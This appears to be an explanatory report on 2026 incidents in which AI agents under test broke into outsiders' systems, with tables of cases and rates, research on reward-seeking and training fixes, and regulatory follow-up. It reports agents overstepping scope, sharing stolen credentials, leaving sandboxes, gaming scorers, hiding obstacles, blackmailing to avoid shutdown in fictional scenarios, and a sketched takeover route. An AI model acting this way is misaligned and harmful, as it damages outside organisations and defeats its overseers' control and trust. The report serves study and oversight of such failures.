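| Case | What the model had to do | Was internet access intended? | Did it know the target was real? | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Turn known software flaws into working attacks | No, only software packages | Yes, and they often knew it was out of scope | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and other account holders |
| Claude models in Irregular's exercises | Find a flag in a simulated network | No | Opus 4.7 did, but thought it was authorised; the others mostly assumed a simulation | Three organisations |
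| Mythos 5 at AISI, main case | Find a flag in a simulated network | Yes | Unclear: it thought GitHub was real but apparently not that the developers were outsiders | Two developers, a student and GitHub |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | The same | Yes | Not established | Outside online services; no known harm |
| OpenAI model in Irregular's exercise | Find hidden information in a simulated environment | No | No, according to OpenAI | One website |
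| Meta model in Irregular's exercise | Reportedly a capture-the-flag exercise | No | Not disclosed | One unnamed company |
| Kimi K3 at Frontier Security | Solve hacking challenges | No | No attack took place | No known outside victim |

### What several developers and testers add

Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all broken into outsiders' systems during tests, so the problem does not come from one company's training methods. One developer might still train its models to stay within scope better than its rivals do, but these cases don't allow a fair comparison because the models had different tasks, instructions and opportunities.

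The cases are not fully independent. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta stem from the same fault at Irregular, and OpenAI's website case arose in the same testing environment. The seven rows in the table come from four testing set-ups: OpenAI's own, Irregular's, AISI's and Frontier Security's. Agents took unauthorised action against outsiders in the first three.

AISI's result is especially useful because it came from a different tester and did not depend on a false statement that there was no internet access. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* mentions commentators who wondered whether the companies' disclosures were a stunt to advertise powerful products. That motive would not explain AISI's disclosure, since AISI has no model to sell and the disclosure embarrassed it.

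### What disclosed incidents cannot show

OpenAI and Meta reported break-ins in Irregular's tests, but neither gave the number of comparable runs, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. We also cannot rank developers by how many incidents they disclose. If one company published eight of its ten incidents and another published four of its 40, the first would look twice as bad, although the second had four times as many incidents.

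Most of these cases became public within about two weeks, partly because one disclosure led others to search. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI's announcement, and Irregular notified OpenAI about the website on July 29, while Anthropic was preparing its own report. The burst of news in July and August therefore doesn't mean that the behaviour became common then, and one of Anthropic's incidents dated from January.

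Companies may also keep quiet about what they find. In September, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had failed for weeks to disclose that its agents were using the site as a message board. Outside researchers had found the agents' posts, and two days later Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers had traced activity to 12 more websites. The researchers believe these agents had permission to use the web and were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders could detect this activity because it left traces on public pages. A break-in at a private database might leave them nothing to find, and the victims Anthropic contacted had not noticed the break-ins on their own systems.

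Larger collections of cases have the same limits. METR has documented 44 incidents at major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In some, agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. A list like this can show that such behaviour recurs, but its length depends on how hard people looked and what they chose to count.

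It is also hard to generalize from these tests to everyday use. AISI ran the models in configurations that the public cannot buy, and it has seen no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. This is only partly reassuring, because even in tests, where testers keep detailed records of what their agents do, AISI needed an alert from a general security tool to discover that one of its agents had been writing to strangers.

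## August to December 2026: whether the model or the test was at fault, and what lowers the risk

By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the outside investigators agreed on most of what the agents had done, but not on whether the models or the tests were at fault. If the tests were at fault, developers can fix much of the problem by building better ones, but if the models were, every customer who gives them tools is exposed to the same tendencies.

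### Four explanations

In July, Anthropic argued, with good reasons, that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its own prompt had misinformed the models about their internet access, and their task, a capture-the-flag exercise, was to attack something. The models relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords and kept working on the exercise throughout. Anthropic thought they would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. But it conceded that a human contestant who had to go as far as Mythos 5 did to publish its harmful package would probably have realised this was no longer an exercise.

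Anthropic moved away from this position in stages. On August 31, it blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, which it called motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. On September 9, it withdrew its confident claims about what the models had believed. The July argument had depended on those claims.

OpenAI accepts that its agents were misaligned, but says the attack on Hugging Face required "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". If so, its customers are unlikely to see anything similar, particularly because its products have instructions and safeguards that the agents in the test lacked.

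A simpler view is that the agents tried too hard to finish what people had asked them to do. In *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem*, Kervin (2026) wrote of the Hugging Face break-in that "nobody told them not to". This view doesn't require hidden ambition, because credentials, internet access and allies are useful to an agent whose goal is a passing score.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, drew a much darker conclusion in her essay on the attack. Six months earlier, a typical published case of reward hacking involved a single agent that edited some tests or read an answer file. In this attack, hundreds of agents worked together for days to defeat a scorer. Compared with the earlier cases, she wrote, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the route she has in mind, agents inside an AI company would first secretly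 keep themselves running on its computers, then bring in newer and more capable models and weaken the company's security until they controlled the development of later systems. She expected agents to be capable of the first step by around the end of February 2027. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI (2026), also worried most about the cooperation, because he fears that AI systems coordinate better and faster than people.

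These views overlap. An agent can try very hard to finish a task in an unusual situation that a careless tester created, and its behaviour can still be a step towards something worse. To find out how much each factor contributed, we can ask what would have happened if only that factor had been different.

### A sealed environment can hide the problem

The effect of the environment is clearest in Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if its partner's exercises had actually been cut off from the internet. But a model that stayed within the scope of its task would also have avoided them.

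| | Sealed environment | Open environment |
|---|---|---|
| Model respects scope | No harm to outsiders | No harm to outsiders |
| Model does not respect scope | No harm to outsiders, but the tendency remains | Harm to outsiders is possible |

Harm requires both an open environment and a model that oversteps, so changing either would have prevented it. Much of the argument over whether the model or the test was at fault is about which one people should have been able to rely on.

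The left-hand column shows how a sealed environment can mislead a developer. Suppose a developer thinks a new model is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful model never attacks outsiders, while a careless one does so in 1% of hard runs if it can reach them. After 1,000 sealed runs without harm, the developer should still think the two equally likely, because both kinds of model would have produced this result. After 1,000 open runs without harm, the developer could almost rule out a careless model, because it would have had only about a one in 23,000 chance (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of causing none. Failed attempts may appear in the records of the sealed runs, but they aren't included in a count of incidents. The same model may later work on a customer's computer, which is usually connected to the internet on purpose.

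Nobody should run 1,000 dangerous tests on the open internet to settle the question. The usual substitute is a simulated internet, but a model that detects the simulation may behave differently from one that does not.

The table also simplifies in two ways. It assumes that a model knows its scope, but Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for an authorised target. It also treats the environment as independent of the model. That fits the Claude models, which found an open connection, but OpenAI's agents turned a closed environment into an open one. The more capable a model is, the less its developer can rely on the left-hand column. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

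### How unusual the circumstances were

OpenAI's explanation depends on the circumstances being rare, but impossible tasks, extreme persistence and contact with other agents are related. An agent with an impossible task tends to keep working, which gives it more time to find a message board, and once a board exists, every later agent may find it too. If each circumstance occurred in one run out of ten, all three would probably coincide more often than the one run out of 1,000 expected if they were unrelated.

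Each ingredient was also fairly common at OpenAI. In the test, 22% of the tasks had never been solved by any model, OpenAI had trained its internal model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. In the British test, agents from a different developer shared accounts without permission. In October, Willison's "best guess" was that a swarm of agents in training had made a series of edits to public wikis, beginning on May 11 and 12. He did not name a company, so this is weak evidence. Still, the behaviour that led to the damage at Hugging Face does not seem to have been rare, though damage on that scale may have been.

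Anthropic's researchers tested the circumstances more directly by simulating a simplified version of the attack. They gave an agent a hacking task that it could not complete honestly and warned it that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count. The agent could get the flag only by attacking a simulated package service and then a simulated Hugging Face, and it could find other agents' notes on how to do this. The researchers made every step easy so that the result would depend more on the model's willingness than on its skill.

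None of eight ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. The circumstances alone therefore didn't make every model attack, and training made a large difference. The ordinary models might still have behaved worse in OpenAI's test, where agents could work for days and exchange thousands of messages with others in the same position.

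### What instructions can change

The instructions given to OpenAI's agents partly prohibited what the agents did, since they restricted each agent to its assigned flaw. But the instructions stated this restriction as a condition for passing, so an agent whose goal was a passing score could treat it as information about the scorer. A plain instruction to leave other people's systems alone might have worked better.

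OpenAI has preliminary evidence that a product's harness and system prompt would lower the risk. After the incident, it built an evaluation of how often a model taking ExploitGym breaks into systems outside the test's scope. For the baseline, it used a short, generic system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) of the kind it gives to research models. It then used the harness and system prompt from one of its products, which encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. With these, the model's tendency to break into such systems could fall to less than 1% of the baseline. OpenAI's report refers to the production version of ChatGPT in one passage and of Codex, its coding agent, in another.

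This is a ratio, so the number of break-ins left would depend on the baseline. For example, if OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents in July, the 700 that joined the attack would be 3.5% of the total. One per cent of that rate is 0.035%, or seven agents. Seven could still do serious damage, since a single agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest. But seven agents might never have found each other, in which case the harm would have fallen by more than 99%.

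OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so its result doesn't separate their effects. The result also concerns break-ins, and milder overstepping may be harder to prevent. Zhang and colleagues counted any action outside an agent's authorisation as overstepping, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol still did this in some runs in OpenAI's own harness.

It is also unclear how long such instructions keep working. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder of the task's scope lost much of its effect on Mythos 5 within three turns. A system prompt comes at the start of a run, so its instructions might also lose their effect during a long one, and some of OpenAI's agents in July worked for days.

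The success of clearer instructions gives some support to the view that the agents were only trying hard to finish a task. But effort alone does not explain why some of them risked their own scores to help others. An agent that was only trying to finish its task could also still be misaligned. OpenAI intended its agents to leave strangers' servers alone, whether or not anyone had written this down. An agent that knows a server is off limits and attacks it for a score gives that limit too little weight, even if the score is its only goal.

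### Different models in the same test

Anthropic's researchers also compared different models in the same situations. In one simulated scenario, the model had to complete a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution was outside its stated scope. The researchers counted runs with severely harmful actions, such as faking an identity, planting malware, deceiving a person or breaking into another organisation's system. In a second scenario, the model had an ordinary programming or data task that it could not finish without testing or crossing the limits of its sandbox.

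| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the same exercise, one model did severe harm in 12% of runs and another in 82%, so the choice of model matters. The instructions matter too, since a note from the operator had completely stopped Opus 4.7 in the replays of its incident.

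The columns also rank the models differently. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, but it did severe harm in a third of the hacking runs. Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave most often, but it was less harmful than several others in the hacking exercise. Respect for scope is apparently not a single trait that one test can measure. The second column is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's belief that the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, because most of the models fairly often tried to leave their sandboxes in tasks unrelated to hacking. How often this would happen in practice depends on how often customers give models tasks that the models cannot complete within their limits.

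The rates are probably higher than they would be in real use. An automated auditor was trying to make the models misbehave, and every model that did severe harm had correctly concluded that at least part of its surroundings was fake. In 24% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. That excuse is worrying because the model also talks to real people.

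In another experiment, the researchers gave newer models the records of the real incidents and let them choose the next action. The newer models did better on average, though not in every situation. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its harmful package, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time and Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, compared with 23% for Mythos 5. But Opus 5 almost never declined once the research model had begun to attack neighbouring systems.

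### How training can teach a model to serve the scorer

On July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a study of a tendency that might help explain it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines "reward-seeking" as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's work. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but the model answers 4 because a stray piece of data indicates that a grader rewards even numbers.

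The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), measures reward-seeking by changing the model's beliefs about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. The researchers changed these beliefs by training the model further on invented articles and textbooks, because it might suspect a test if they simply told it what the grader wanted.

They made two copies of the same model and trained them on opposite stories. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards "list comprehensions", a compact way of writing a repeated operation in the Python language, while users prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The measure is

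grader gap = C₁ − C₂,

where C₁ is how often the first copy uses comprehensions instead of loops, and C₂ is how often the second copy does.

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%. The gap is 50 points in the direction of the grader's preference. If the model followed users' preferences instead, the gap would be negative. If reading about comprehensions merely made the model use them more, both copies would do so and the effect would cancel out.

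Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to be larger in later versions. When the invented documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small. Training had apparently made the model more responsive to the grader in particular.

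The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. Whether a late version kept the promise depended heavily on which grader the invented documents had described, one that rewards honesty or one that rewards finishing the task. This mattered much less for an early version.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. The average gap was 86 points for one based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less for another, based on Kimi K2.5, but Redwood had judged that this model had learned to reward hack less thoroughly.

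This finding makes it more plausible that training produced the interest in the scorer that led so many agents to join the attack on Hugging Face. The evidence is indirect because o3 is older than the models in the attack. The study also points to another way a tendency can stay hidden. A reward-seeking model may behave well in a safety test because it expects the test to reward good behaviour, then behave differently when it thinks nobody is scoring it.

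Anthropic came closer to isolating the effect of training by creating the reward-hacking model that later attacked the simulated Hugging Face. It trained the model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree.

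Some, but not all, of the environments in a normal training run are flawed. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after finding signs of reward hacking. In April, it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking or broken tasks. Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents, and that gaps in it contributed to the incidents that happened.

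The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to go further after serious incidents, for example by removing particular parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. Such experiments would directly test OpenAI's account of how its agents learned to cheat and cooperate.

### Training that lowers the risk

Training can also reduce misbehaviour, and the content of the training examples matters a great deal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied an older failure, in which Claude 4 models in fictional workplace scenarios sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. The researchers concluded that the models misbehaved mainly because this training did not carry over well to situations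 where they could act.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model had behaved well. This only reduced its average rate of misbehaviour in three tests from 22% to 15%. They then trained it on new examples in which the model also reasoned about its values while making the right choice. This reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of examples reduced it to about 1%.

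A very different set of examples worked about as well, with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, without using a tool or facing the dilemma itself. The researchers had Claude revise each draft answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. When they skipped this step, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training.

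This model also did better on a broader safety assessment than models trained on scenarios like those in the tests. The broader result matters because a developer can train a model to pass a particular test without changing much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, almost never blackmailed anyone after training on such scenarios, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did.

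Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. With a large set of these, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In an experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical later training can adopt different values if they first trained on different descriptions of their intended behaviour.

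Kutasov and colleagues do not believe these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. Anthropic had used the methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, yet Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew to be real. Training a model not to blackmail an engineer may not teach it to give up on a hacking exercise.

In some of its training, Anthropic took existing tasks, made them impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. The company trained one version of Mythos 5 with early examples of these tasks, and another without them but with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. The second version, which Anthropic released, did slightly worse in safety tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs, and Anthropic's employees found it much more usable.

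Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, its researchers resumed training from a midpoint version of Mythos 5 with a broader set of alignment tasks. Another model then judged biased reasoning in simulated scenarios on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The average was 5.2 for the midpoint version, 4.1 for the Mythos 5 that Anthropic released, and 2.8 for the version with the extra tasks. The difference in real incidents could be larger or smaller. But part of the cause seems to be that Anthropic chose the model people preferred to work with, which had less practice at giving up.

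### September to December

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a new case of unplanned access, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. In response, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. This happened less than a month after OpenAI's report attributed the Hugging Face attack to a rare combination of events. The response was much stronger than in June, when on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue. OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the live internet, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have added monitoring and ways to stop a run quickly.

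In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its next models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex made such omissions much less common. The omissions matter because reporting an obstacle is the main alternative to working around it, and a user who isn't told a file is missing can't supply it.

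The improvement may also be smaller than tests suggest. According to the system card, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will overstate how well it behaves elsewhere.

Models have become much better at breaking into systems. On December 1, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models took over AISI's hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. The conditions favoured the models, because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given them extra access at the start. GPT-5.6 Sol had never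 succeeded on this network, but its agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a model that fails such a test can still help to harm a real company.

A model that makes fewer unauthorised attacks than its predecessor is better aligned by that measure, but it can still do more damage if it is more skilled. Suppose a model makes one unauthorised attack in every 1,000 runs and 5% of its attacks succeed. Over 100,000 runs, it makes 100 attacks and breaks into five systems. If its successor attacks a tenth as often but succeeds 90% of the time, it makes ten attacks and breaks into nine systems.

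This is also the most convincing part of Cotra's argument. The agents in the July attack were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. She thinks they could easily have hidden if that had been their aim, and investigators would then have found much less evidence. Her figure of 50% is less convincing because it has no agreed scale, and the newer Claude models' results don't suggest that every tendency is getting worse.

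The dispute over cause may soon have legal consequences. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. In October, The Next Web had reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Since August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the companies could avoid a fine because the break-ins happened during tests, even though the organisations affected had no part in the tests.
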